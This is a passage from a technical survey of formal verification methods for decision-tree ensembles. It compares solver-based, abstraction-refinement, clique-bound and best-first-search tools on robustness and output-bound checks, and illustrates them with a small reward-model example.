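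The first test used models that predict house prices in King County, Washington, from 19 features. For each of 200 houses, the solver checked whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet each could move the predicted price by more than $100,000. The models had 50 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 10. The solver settled every case within the ten-minute limit for models with fewer than 500 trees, but ran out of time on 16% of cases for models with 500.

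Handwritten digits were harder. Einziger and colleagues took 200 MNIST images and allowed every pixel to change by 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
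| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The low 15% in the last row reflects the solver's limits more than the model's robustness. The solver left 60% of the images undecided, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere between 15% and 75%. The most accurate model also had the most undecided images.

The number of features alone does not explain the timeouts. A colour image in the traffic-sign dataset has 3,072 features, about four times as many as a digit image, yet only 1% of the checks on traffic signs timed out, even for large models. Between 78% and 88% of the signs were robust.

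Two of the results show that a model can be confident or accurate without being robust. One model was 95% confident that an image showed a 1. After barely visible changes of at most 3 per pixel, it was 90% confident that the image showed a 7. Models with nearly equal accuracy also differed widely in robustness. An ensemble of 100 trees with depth 4 was 95.6% accurate, and the solver proved it robust on 53% of the images. An ensemble of 18 trees with depth 20 was 95.8% accurate, but the solver proved it robust on only 27.5% of the images and found counterexamples for all the rest.

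### From one counterexample to all of them

A single counterexample shows that a rule fails but not how widely. Sato and colleagues at Hitachi wanted a set of boxes that together contain every violating input, so that a filter in front of the model could divert those inputs to other software.

The procedure starts from one counterexample and grows a box around it. At each step, it takes a thin slab next to one face of the box and runs the solver on that slab alone. If the slab contains a violation, the procedure adds the slab to the box. When no adjacent slab contains a violation, it excludes the box from the formula and searches for a violation elsewhere. It stops when the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that every violation lies in one of the boxes.

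In the running example, the procedure might start at h = 6, r = 8, l = 7 with slabs of width 1. The box grows upwards to the edge of the domain in all three features, and downwards in each feature until the next slab contains no violation. The resulting box covers h from 5 to 10, r from 7 to 10 and l from 6 to 10. The formula is unsatisfiable once this box is excluded, so these are all the responses that break the rule.

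Here the box is almost exact, but in general it also contains inputs that satisfy the rule. The procedure therefore cuts large boxes along the edges of violation-free slabs and discards any piece that the solver proves free of violations.

Sato and colleagues tested the method on a house-price model with 100 trees of depth 3 and seven features, over the ranges in the training data. The solver proved in about a second that no predicted price reaches $10 million. It refuted the requirements that every predicted price exceed $50,000 and that a house with at least 7,000 square feet of living space be priced at $500,000 or more. Mapping the violations of the living-space rule took 822 solver runs and about 18 minutes, and cutting the box left 74% of its original volume. For the $50,000 rule, the procedure exceeded its 24-hour limit once the model had 190 trees.

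For a rule about single inputs, a simpler safeguard is to check the model's output each time it runs, which blocks only actual violations. Sato and colleagues prefer the filter because it acts before the model runs. For a reward model, the boxes may be more useful to a developer who wants to know where the model goes wrong, since they describe the faulty region in terms of the features helpful, risky and long.

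### Prune, solve, divide

Devos and colleagues designed a procedure that accepts any question expressible as an SMT formula, including questions about pairs of inputs, such as monotonicity. It repeats three operations:

1. Remove every branch that the question makes unreachable.
2. Run the solver on what remains, with a time limit.
3. If time runs out, divide the domain in two at one of the ensemble's own thresholds and treat each half as a new problem.

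The procedure chooses the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, summed over the two halves. For the rule about r > 4, two leaves in T1 and three in T2 remain after pruning. Dividing at l = 6 makes two leaves unreachable in the lower half and one in the upper half, for a total of three, while dividing at h = 5 or r = 7 gives a total of two. The reward is at most −1 where l ≤ 6, so the rule holds there, and all the counterexamples are in the other half.

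The halves are independent, so several computers can work on them at once. If a run is interrupted, the rule is still proved for every part for which the solver returned "unsatisfiable". The undecided parts may contain only inputs that cannot occur, in which case an expert can exclude them and start again.

The researchers tested the procedure on a boosted ensemble of 50 trees that misclassified 2.66% of MNIST test images. For each of 250 images and each of the nine wrong digits, they checked whether changes of less than 10 per pixel could make the ensemble predict that digit. Their procedure proved every case in which no such change exists. The faster but incomplete verifier by Chen and colleagues failed to prove 5.7% of the cases.

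A second test used a constraint that combines two norms. Each pixel could change by less than 75, the total change across all pixels had to be less than 3,000, and the model had to give the wrong digit a probability of at least 99%. Every run finished in 10 to 45 seconds. Such a constraint adds only a few lines to an SMT formula, while a specialised robustness tool would need new code to handle it.

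Pruning mattered more than the division on the digits. It removed about 80% of the leaves, since a small change to an image leaves most branches out of reach. Less can be pruned for questions about the whole domain, and the division mattered more there. One such question concerned a model that predicted the view counts of YouTube videos from the words in their titles and descriptions, and asked whether adding a single word could change the prediction by a factor of 100. The solver alone timed out on some of the 50 versions of this question, but the full procedure answered all of them. In one case, adding the word "remix" raised the predicted views from 200,000 to 30 million.

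A requirement is also harder to check when it is close to the boundary between true and false. On a model with 30 trees that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Devos and colleagues looked for two people who differ only in sex and receive opposite predictions, each with confidence of at least p. For p up to 0.8 the solver found such pairs fairly easily, and for p above 0.85 it proved that none exist. For values between 0.8 and 0.85, it gave no answer within 20 minutes. The same probably holds for a limit on a reward. A generous limit should be easy to prove and one that is much too low should be easy to refute, but a limit just above the true maximum can take far longer to prove.

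### Bounding a whole box of inputs

Abstraction refinement needs no logic solver. The checker takes a box of inputs and finds the leaves that the box can reach in each tree. It adds up the smallest reachable leaf value from each tree, then the largest, to get an interval that contains every output for inputs in the box. If the whole interval satisfies the property, the property holds for the box. If the whole interval violates it, any input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise the checker splits the box and repeats the calculation on the pieces.

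For the rule about r > 4, the first box contains all responses with a risk above 4. T1 can be −3 or −1, and T2 can be anything from 0 to 2, so the reward lies between −3 and 1. This settles nothing, and the checker splits the box along the tests of T1:

| Box (with r > 4) | T1 | T2 | Bounds on R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all h and l | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −3 to 1 | split on T1 |
| h ≤ 5 | −3 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | proved |
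| h > 5 | −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | split on T2 |
| h > 5, l ≤ 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 | proved |
| h > 5, l > 6, r ≤ 7 | −1 | 1 | 0 | proved |
| h > 5, l > 6, r > 7 | −1 | 2 | 1 | counterexample |

If the rule covered only risks above 4 and up to 7, the maxima over the first box would be −1 and 1, which add up to 0, so the checker would finish without splitting the box.

This way of splitting guarantees that refinement ends. Once the checker has split a box along one tree's tests, each piece lies inside a single leaf of that tree, so the tree contributes one exact number. Each round leaves one fewer tree whose contribution is uncertain. With K trees, the bounds are exact after at most K rounds, and an exact output either satisfies the property or violates it. The check is therefore complete, although the number of boxes can grow exponentially with K. Refinement is not guaranteed to end for programs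 in general. Urban and Miné point out that a widely used refinement method, which has checked Windows device drivers, sometimes fails to terminate.

### VoTE in low and high dimensions

John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani of Linköping University developed VoTE. Its first version, presented in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, computed a quick interval bound and, if that was inconclusive, used a separate, exact enumeration of all combinations of leaves.

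The quick bound alone proved in a fraction of a second that a random forest's predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. This is unsurprising because each leaf normally holds a proportion of training examples, and an average of proportions is always in that range. For boosted ensembles, the bound was too loose, so VoTE had to enumerate.

Enumeration worked well for models with few features. In one case study, models with six inputs predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. The largest random forest had 25 trees of depth up to 20, and VoTE checked its robustness for 3,000 test inputs in 2,520 seconds. In theory, such a forest could have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, but the trees test the same six features repeatedly, so no input can produce most of these combinations. The forest was 94.5% accurate, and its decision was robust to changes of 0.05 in each normalised feature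 for 29.6% of the inputs.

Training for robustness can make robustness harder to prove. The researchers then added noisy copies of the examples to the training data to improve robustness. For the same size of forest, the robust share rose only to 32.7%, while the checking time rose to 53,387 seconds, or almost 15 hours. They suggest that trees trained on clean data have many short branches, and that the noisy data made the trees grow fuller.

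Enumeration scaled poorly to images because two trees choosing from 784 pixels seldom test the same ones, so few combinations of leaves conflict. On MNIST, VoTE could enumerate all combinations for ensembles of four trees with depth 10, but the researchers stopped the run for five trees after 72 hours. To make robustness checks feasible, they allowed changes only within a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which they moved across the image.

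*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, a second 2019 paper by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, merged the two techniques into the loop described above. This cut the time to check a collision-detection forest of 25 trees with depth 15 from 1,637 seconds to 2. The loop also made it possible to check changes to the whole image at once. For a digit-recognition forest of 50 trees with depth 10, checking the roughly 10,500 test images took a little over two hours, but checks on models with 75 trees of that depth did not finish within seven hours.

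When changes were restricted to the moving window, 80.8% of the images were robust for that forest, but when all pixels could change by the same small amount, only 31.4% were. Both figures come from exact checks of the same model. Narrowing a property to make it tractable can therefore make a model look much better than checking the property of interest would.

### Silva and the comparison with VoTE

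Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed a general theory of refinement on trees. Abstract interpretation is a framework for analysing programs by computing with sets of values instead of single values. They proved that their algorithm is complete if the chosen kind of set can represent the outcome of every test exactly. Boxes can do this for tests of the form xᵢ ≤ θ if their sides may be open or closed, because an input that fails the test has xᵢ > θ. Octagons would do the same for trees that test sums or differences of two features.

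The tool Silva first examines the boxes most likely to contain a counterexample. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, with changes of up to 1 in every pixel, it checked a random forest of 25 trees with depth 25 in 29 seconds. The forest was 96.2% accurate, and its answer was stable for 39.4% of the images. For 50 trees, Silva took about 15 minutes with a limit of one second per image, and found that between 41.6% and 44.6% of the images were stable. The range accounts for images left undecided because of timeouts, which makes it more informative than a count of proofs alone.

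A few inputs can take up most of the running time. Ranzato and Zanella also tested boosted ensembles on a dataset of electric motor signals with 48 features. For 25 trees of depth 7, Silva settled 99.79% of the inputs within 30 seconds each, but one input took about 23 minutes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had noticed a similar effect with images of digits, where a single image once accounted for 34% of a run's time. Timings based on a small sample of inputs can therefore be badly misleading.

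Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found 16% of images robust for a boosted digit model with 50 trees of depth 10, while Ranzato and Zanella found 94% for a model of the same size. Both studies allowed changes of up to 1 per pixel, and both models were between 95% and 96% accurate. The checkers do not explain the gap, because VoTE reported 92.4% for a model that Ranzato and Zanella trained with their own settings. A likely cause is the learning rate, which scales the contribution of each new tree. Ranzato and Zanella kept the training library's default, whereas the first VoTE paper had raised the rate to 0.5. If the learning rate is the cause, it changed robustness far more than the number or depth of the trees did in either study.

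Ranzato and Zanella found Silva faster than VoTE on most of the larger models, but the two tools had checked separately trained ensembles. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) repeated the comparison on identical models, with the same limit of 60 seconds per image. This time VoTE was slightly faster. For a forest of 75 trees with depth 5, it took 7,860 seconds and left 84 images undecided, compared with 9,710 seconds and 91 images for Silva. VoTE also used far less memory, 68 megabytes against Silva's 51 gigabytes. It stores few boxes because it follows one sequence of splits at a time and never goes deeper than the number of trees.

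Low memory use makes it practical to check many images in parallel. On 32 processor cores, VoTE finished the same task in 296 seconds but left 11 more images undecided. Whenever the two tools decided the same number of images, they reported the same number of robust ones. Since the programs were written independently, this agreement is some evidence that neither contains a serious error.

The 2021 paper also applied VoTE to a policy for ACAS Xu, an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system observes another aircraft and advises the pilot to turn or carry on. Researchers had earlier represented it with 45 neural networks and written ten requirements for its advice. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani drew two million inputs for each network and labelled them with that network's advice. They replaced any example that broke a requirement, and trained a boosted ensemble of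 200 trees with depth 10 on half of the data.

Each ensemble agreed with more than 95% of the held-out examples, and none had seen a violation among the million examples used in training. VoTE still found violations, at inputs between those examples, in 7 of the 175 combinations of ensemble and requirement, and proved the other 168 safe. Most checks took about a second, and the longest took about ten minutes. The requirements cover single pieces of advice, not whole flights. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* addresses safety over a whole run, and groups states by which of a chosen set of statements are true of them instead of by boxes.

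### Real numbers and running code

A proof about a formula applies to the deployed model only if the formula and the model agree on every input. SMT solvers for this kind of formula compute with exact fractions, and mixed-integer solvers work within small tolerances, but deployed tree models often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. This mismatch can affect the thresholds, the sum and the comparisons.

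Thresholds are the simplest case. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the nearest value is about 0.1000000015. Suppose a tree stores this value as its threshold, but its exported text file gives "0.1", which the solver reads as exactly one tenth. An input of 0.1, also stored in 32 bits, then passes the test x ≤ 0.1 in the running program but fails it in the formula.

Some libraries send an input to the left when x ≤ θ and others only when x < θ, and this difference matters more. Devos and colleagues, whose models come from the XGBoost library, write the test with "<", while the running example uses "≤". The two versions differ only when a feature exactly equals a threshold, which is rare for continuous measurements but common for whole-number ratings. If a person or a language model rates risk from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, many responses will have a risk of exactly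 4. With h = 6 and l = 5, such a response has a reward of 3 under "≤" and −1 under "<".

Einziger and colleagues define a model as robust if every input change smaller than ε moves the output by at most δ. Their formula is instead satisfied by any change of at most ε that moves the output by at least δ. It covers every real violation, so "unsatisfiable" is still a proof of robustness, but the solver may also return a counterexample that the definition permits. Tree outputs move in jumps, so a movement of exactly δ is quite possible. In the running example, raising h past 5 changes the reward by exactly 2, which the definition permits for δ = 2 but the formula counts as a violation.

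Tools also treat ties differently. When two classes have equal scores, Silva returns both, so a small change that produces a tie counts as a loss of stability. Many programs would return the first class on the list, so the same change might not affect their decision.

Boosting libraries often add a constant, called the base score, to the sum of the trees. If an encoding leaves it out, every output is wrong by the same amount. Responses with h > 5, l > 6 and 4 < risk ≤ 7 have a reward of exactly 0, so the system rejects them. If the encoding had omitted a base score of 0.5, the deployed system would accept them all, and the proof that no response in this risk range has a positive reward would not hold for the deployed model.

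The order of addition can also change a decision. Suppose three trees contribute 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The exact sum is 0, which means rejection. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in this order gives about 0.000000015, which means acceptance, but adding 0.3 last gives exactly 0. The first VoTE paper, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, handles this by imitating the libraries it supports. It uses 32-bit numbers and adds up all the trees' values before dividing by the number of trees. The paper warns that a library that divides each tree's value first may produce different results.

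Conversion between file formats is another source of error. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prepared their comparison with Silva, they found that Silva stored leaf values as 32-bit integers and rescaled them during the analysis, while VoTE used 64-bit floating-point numbers. They added the same rescaling to VoTE. They also converted each model to VoTE's format and back, and confirmed that the result matched the original. This test catches a threshold or leaf that the conversion altered, but it would miss an error made in both directions, such as reading "<" as "≤".

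A developer can catch such mistakes with little compute by running the deployed model on each counterexample, since any disagreement reveals a fault in the encoding. Proofs can't be tested this way, but the developer can compare the formula and the program on many inputs, including some exactly on the thresholds.

To handle rounding in the sum, a checker can instead prove slightly more than the rule requires. Adding 100 leaf values between −1 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic produces an error of at most about 0.0006. If a solver proves that the exact sum is never above −0.001, the computed reward cannot be positive either, whatever the order of addition. When the true maximum is closer to the limit than this, the checker has to reproduce the program's arithmetic. SMT solvers can do so by modelling floating-point operations bit by bit, but this usually takes much longer.

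## Clique bounds and best-first search over boxes, 2019 to 2024

VoTE and Silva start from a box of inputs and split it. Chen and colleagues instead start from the leaves and work out which leaves of different trees the same input can reach. This turns the check into a graph problem and gives a fast way to compute bounds. The tool Veritas, published in 2021, searches the same graph for the combination of leaves with the highest output and returns concrete inputs as well as bounds.

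### Leaves as the nodes of a graph

The graph has one node for each leaf in the ensemble, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge connects leaves from different trees. If the question concerns only some inputs, such as those with r > 7 or those within distance ε of a given response, the checker first deletes every leaf whose box contains none of them.

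A clique is a set of nodes in which every two nodes share an edge. A clique with one leaf from each of the K trees therefore consists of leaves whose boxes overlap pairwise. It corresponds to a real output only if a single input lies in all K boxes. For shapes in general, pairwise overlap does not guarantee this. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet, but no point lies on all three.

If every two boxes in a set of K boxes overlap, then all K share a common region. To prove this, first take a single feature, so that each box is an interval (lₖ, rₖ], and number the intervals so that the last one has the largest lower end, l_K. Every other interval overlaps the last one, so its upper end is above l_K. The smallest upper end, r_min, is therefore also above l_K, and the interval (l_K, r_min] is not empty. Its points are above every lower end and no higher than any upper end, so they lie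 in all K intervals. With several features, the same argument gives a non-empty interval for each feature, and together these intervals form a box contained in all K boxes.

Each clique with one leaf per tree is thus a reachable combination of leaves, and the ensemble's highest output is the largest sum of leaf values over all such cliques. The boxes of these combinations cover the whole input space without overlapping. Chen and colleagues left this implicit, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) states it as a lemma.

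The argument works for changes measured under L∞ because the allowed inputs form a box, which the proof can treat like the other boxes. It can fail under L2, where the allowed inputs form a ball, because a ball can intersect each of two overlapping boxes without intersecting their overlap. The same problem arises with oblique trees because their leaves have slanted sides.

### When an exact check takes polynomial time

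For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues proved that an exact robustness check takes time

min( O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ) )

where O leaves out constant factors. The first term is the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The second comes from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, which limits how many of the largest cliques such a graph can have.

A simpler bound on the number of reachable leaf combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, d. The K trees contain at most K(n − 1) tests, which cut each feature into at most K(n − 1) + 1 intervals and the input space into at most (K(n − 1) + 1)ᵈ cells. No test separates two inputs in the same cell, so every reachable combination fills at least one cell, and there are never more combinations than cells. In the running example, the thresholds cut r into three intervals and h and l into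 two each, which makes 12 cells for the ten reachable combinations.

The check takes polynomial time if either the number of features or the number of trees is fixed. This is consistent with the NP-completeness proof, which uses ensembles with one feature for every logical variable. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, nᴷ is about 10¹⁸⁰. The second term is about 2 × 10¹² with three features, which is within reach of a computer, but about 3 × 10²⁰ with five, and it is far too large to be useful for the 784 pixels of a digit image. A reward model that takes a handful of ratings as input is therefore much easier to check in the worst case than one that uses hundreds of features.

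### Merging trees step by step

Most ensembles have too many trees and features for full enumeration, so Chen and colleagues compute an upper bound on the output and tighten it in stages. They start by adding each tree's maximum output, which gives 5 in the running example.

The checker next merges T1 and T2. It replaces each of the ten overlapping pairs of leaves with one leaf, whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum of the pair's values. The largest value is 4, so the bound falls from 5 to 4. This bound is exact because no trees are left to merge.

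With eight trees, merging in pairs produces four groups, then two, then one. After each stage, the bound is the sum of each group's largest value. The bound never rises, because a merged group's largest value is at most the sum of the largest values of the two groups that formed it. It can stay too high as long as leaves in different groups conflict, since the checker has not yet compared them. The procedure is an anytime algorithm, meaning a user can stop it after any stage and still have a valid bound. But each stage can take far more computation than the one before, because the number of new leaves in a group may grow exponentially with the number of trees in it.

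A binary search turns a bound on the output into a bound on the robustness radius. For each trial distance ε, the checker deletes the leaves that no input within ε can reach, then bounds how far the output can move toward the other decision. If the bound rules out a change of decision, the checker tries a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. Chen and colleagues use ten steps.

A loose output bound can shrink the certified radius. Suppose a system flags a response for review when R > 4.5, and consider the response h = 8, r = 5.5, l = 9. No change to this response can trigger the flag, because R never exceeds 4. Without merging, the checker can prove this only for changes of up to 1.5. If larger changes are allowed, the range of r includes values at or below 4, where T1 can be 3, and values above 7, where T2 can be 2. The checker adds these to get a bound of 5, which is above 4.5. After merging,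 it can prove that changes of any size are safe.

The method accepts any box of inputs, so it can also test a single feature at a given input. With h = 8 and r = 2 fixed, the reward stays at 3 or 4 as l varies from 0 to 10, which proves that length is irrelevant to that decision. The same test fails at h = 8 and r = 9. A successful test is a proof about one decision, whereas the usual feature importance scores describe the model as a whole and provide no guarantees.

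### Hundreds of times faster, for a weaker answer

Chen and colleagues compared merging with the 2016 mixed-integer program on boosted ensembles for nine datasets. For six of the datasets, the table gives the average time per input and the certified radius as a fraction of the exact radius.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | MILP | Merging | Certified ÷ exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 0.99 |
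| Webspam | 254 | 100 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s | 0.66 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 54 | 80 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 0.79 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 200 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 0.86 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 28 | 300 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 0.79 |

On HIGGS, merging was more than 3,000 times faster than the MILP solver, but it computes less. The MILP solver returns the exact radius and the nearest counterexample, while merging returns a lower bound on the radius and gives no counterexample unless it merges all the trees. On webspam, that bound was only about two thirds of the true radius. If a required radius lies between the bound and the true radius, the model meets the requirement but merging cannot prove it.

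The ratios for the last four datasets in the table are also less precise. The MILP solver was so slow on these that the researchers ran it on only 50 inputs and compared its average with merging's average over 500.

Dropping the whole-number requirement from the MILP was not a good shortcut. On HIGGS, the relaxation took 50 minutes per input and certified about an eighth of the exact radius. Mišić's relaxation had come within a few percent of the optimum, but its problem was to maximise an output rather than minimise a distance. A variant that also checks for conflicts between neighbouring groups in the last stage of merging raised the HIGGS ratio from 0.79 to 0.82, but took 22 seconds instead of 1.29.

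The researchers repeated the comparison on ensembles trained to be robust. For MNIST, the MILP took 615 seconds per image, while merging took 12.6 seconds and certified a radius 0.96 times the exact one. The model classified 98.0% of test images correctly. Its verified accuracy was 78%, meaning that for 78% of test images the model was correct and the verifier proved that changing every pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not alter the answer. The verifier is incomplete, so the true share of robust images could be higher.

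### Best-first search

Merging treats all combinations alike, including the many that could never produce a high output. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, replaced it with a search that extends the most promising combination first. Their tool, Veritas, treats every query as a maximisation:

maximise T(x) over all x that satisfy the constraints

An output bound already has this form. For a robustness query, the constraints keep x close to the given input, and the tool pushes the output as far as possible toward the other decision. For queries about pairs of inputs, it again uses two copies of the model and maximises T(x₂) − T(x₁).

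Veritas uses the standard A* search algorithm to build a clique one tree at a time. A partial combination contains one leaf from each of the first few trees. Its score is the sum of those leaves' values plus an optimistic estimate for the remaining trees, which adds up the largest value in each tree among the leaves that still overlap all the chosen ones. The estimate may be too high, because the best leaves of two remaining trees may conflict with each other, but it is never too low. Veritas repeatedly takes the partial combination with the highest score and makes a new combination from it for each compatible leaf of the next tree.

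For the maximum of R, the search starts with no leaves and a score of 3 + 2 = 5. Extending this by the leaves of T1 gives four partial combinations:

| Leaf of T1 | Value so far | Best compatible leaf of T2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 4, h ≤ 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r ≤ 4, h > 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| r > 4, h ≤ 5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| r > 4, h > 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The highest score is now 4, which proves R ≤ 4 before the search has found any input that reaches this value. Veritas extends the second row by the leaves of T2 and obtains complete combinations with scores 3 and 4. No other score is above 4, so 4 is the maximum, and any input in the box r ≤ 4, h > 5, l > 6 reaches it. The search never extended the other three rows, whereas merging had to compare all 12 pairs.

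When the search runs out of time, the highest remaining score is still an upper bound. To get a lower bound early, Veritas can multiply the optimistic estimate by a factor ε between 0 and 1. This favours nearly complete combinations, so the tool soon finds a complete one. The model's output at an input in that combination's box is a lower bound on the maximum. If all leaf values are non-negative, the true maximum is at most that output divided by ε. The tool then gradually raises ε to find better inputs.

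### Tighter bounds than merging

Devos and colleagues compared the exact MILP, merging and Veritas on seven datasets. They used as many trees, of the same depth, as Chen and colleagues had, but tuned the learning rate themselves. The percentages give the average certified radius relative to the exact one:

| Dataset | MILP | Merging | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 37.3 s | 2.88 s, 56.9% | 0.51 s, 99.2% |
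| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 0.25 s, 86.8% | 6.47 s, 90.8% |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.87 s, 46.3% | 1.45 s, 88.1% |
| IJCNN1 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s, 90% | 0.33 s, 99.5% |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 4.26 s, 83.5% | 2.21 s, 85.5% |
| Webspam | 36.2 s | 1.17 s, 68.5% | 1.34 s, 94.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.66 s | 0.07 s, 91.7% | 1.60 s, 95.1% |

Veritas certified a larger radius than merging on every dataset, though it was slower on three. On HIGGS, merging reached less than half the exact radius, compared with 79% in the original study, so the quality of its bound depends heavily on how the model was trained.

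The MILP also did much better than in 2019, partly because the commercial solver had improved. On the 1,000-tree ensemble that distinguishes the digits 2 and 6, it was exact and faster than Veritas, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why. For a single reward model, the MILP is therefore worth trying before settling for a bound.

Stopping the MILP early saves almost no time on robustness queries, even though its solver maintains both upper and lower bounds. The MILP ran for 114 hours across all these experiments, and stopping each run once the two bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved 12 minutes. Merging can stop early, but only at a few points. On ten Covertype inputs, two stages took 0.43 seconds on average and three stages took 11 seconds. With four stages, the program ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory before producing a result. Veritas never needed more than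 150 megabytes in these tests.

The hardest query is the one Mišić studied, which is to find the ensemble's highest output over all inputs, not just those near a given input. The 2020 preprint of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* reports a stress test on this query, using ensembles of 50 to 400 trees and a two-minute limit. Veritas found much tighter bounds than merging on all four datasets, but in two cases it found no concrete input in time and so had no lower bound.

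The preprint also reports on thousands of random queries, which restrict some features to random ranges and ask for the maximum. The table shows how many of them each tool solved exactly within 30 seconds:

| Dataset | Features | Veritas, 25 trees | Merging, 25 trees | Veritas, 200 trees | Merging, 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | 100% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 17.5% |
| Covertype | 54 | 100% | 42.5% | 46.4% | 8.1% |
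| Higgs | 33 | 74.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Allstate (insurance claims) | 130 | 85.8% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 5.3% |

With 200 trees, the dataset with the fewest features was by far the easiest, which is consistent with the complexity bound, but Higgs was harder than Covertype despite having fewer features. Tree depth mattered as much as the number of trees. On Higgs, Veritas solved 78.3% of queries at depth 3 and 7.5% at depth 8. When Veritas did not finish, its bounds were often still useful. On every dataset except Higgs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases.

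### What a maximiser found on the football pitch

In one case study in the 2021 paper, Devos and colleagues exposed a fault in the training data by searching for a model's highest outputs. They trained an ensemble of 100 trees to predict whether a shot in football leads to a goal, then used Veritas to find 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted chance of scoring. Many were from directly in front of the goal, as expected, but others were from beside the corner flag.

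The data contained only 11 shots from within about five metres of the corner, and 8 of them were goals. This is probably because the people who label matches record a kick from there as a pass or a cross unless it produces a goal or a save. The model had learned this bias in the labels, and the maximiser found it.

### More than two classes

Verifiers used to handle models with more than two classes by comparing two classes at a time. This works for ordinary robustness because the decision can change exactly when another class can score higher than the original one.

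Checking pairs of classes separately fails when the question is whether the model can ever choose one particular class. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) gives a counterexample with a forest of three trees over age, height and body mass index. Class 0 beats class 1 only for people under 40 who are shorter than 200 cm, and it beats class 2 only for people who are at least 200 cm tall. No one meets both conditions, so the forest never predicts class 0. A checker that looks at each pair separately finds only that class 0 can beat each of the other classes, so it cannot tell this forest from one that does predict class 0.

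The extension of Veritas considers all the classes together by maximising the target class's score minus the highest score among its rivals. For a partial combination, the optimistic estimate sums the largest reachable leaf values for the target and the smallest for each rival. If the maximum is above zero, the search has found an input that receives the target class, and if it is below zero, no such input exists.

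Devos, Cascioli and Davis asked about 136,000 questions of the form "can a small change make the model choose this class?" On the six real datasets, comparing classes in pairs was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted ensembles and 9% to 27% for random forests. The joint search answered all of them, but the researchers had kept the models small enough to avoid timeouts. It was slower than the pairwise check on boosted ensembles, taking 0.84 seconds per question on MNIST compared with less than 0.01 seconds. A boosted ensemble has separate trees for each class, and the joint search has to handle all of them at once. In a random forest, the classes share the same trees, and the joint search was sometimes faster.

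The same distinction matters for a controller with several actions. The property "never brake hard here" concerns one particular action, so pairwise checks may not settle it. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* has since used Veritas in place of an SMT solver.

### Many queries on the same model

Measuring a model's robustness usually means checking thousands of inputs, and the tools described so far start from scratch on each one. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that the counterexamples for one model tend to change the same few features. Among 10,000 counterexamples for an MNIST model, fewer than a tenth of the pixels were each changed in more than 5% of them.

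Their method solves a few hundred queries first and counts how often each feature changes. A statistical test is then used to choose how many of the most frequently changed features to keep, from 5% to 40% of the total. For each later input, the method holds all the other features fixed, removes the branches this makes unreachable, and searches the smaller ensemble under a strict time limit. A counterexample for the smaller ensemble is always valid for the full one, because the fixed features have the same values in both. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the full ensemble has none, since a counterexample might require changing a fixed feature. In the experiments, the reduced search missed 6.4% of the existing counterexamples on average.

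The safer "mixed" setting runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails, so it finds every counterexample that the full search would find. Cascioli and colleagues report that the reduced search alone was 9 times faster on average and up to 36 times faster, while the mixed setting was 4 times faster on average and up to 21 times faster. These gains come from inputs that have counterexamples. For a robust input, the mixed setting still has to run the full search after a short, unsuccessful reduced search. The method is well suited to collecting counterexamples for retraining a reward model, but it does not speed up proofs of robustness.

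Another way to reuse work is to list every reachable combination of leaves once and answer all later queries from the list. *OC-space*, a paper from 2026, finds that building this list is often feasible in practice, although its length can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Many verification tasks then take time linear or quadratic in the length of the list, and this approach can be faster than tools built for a single task.

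## Training ensembles that are cheap to check, 2019 to 2025

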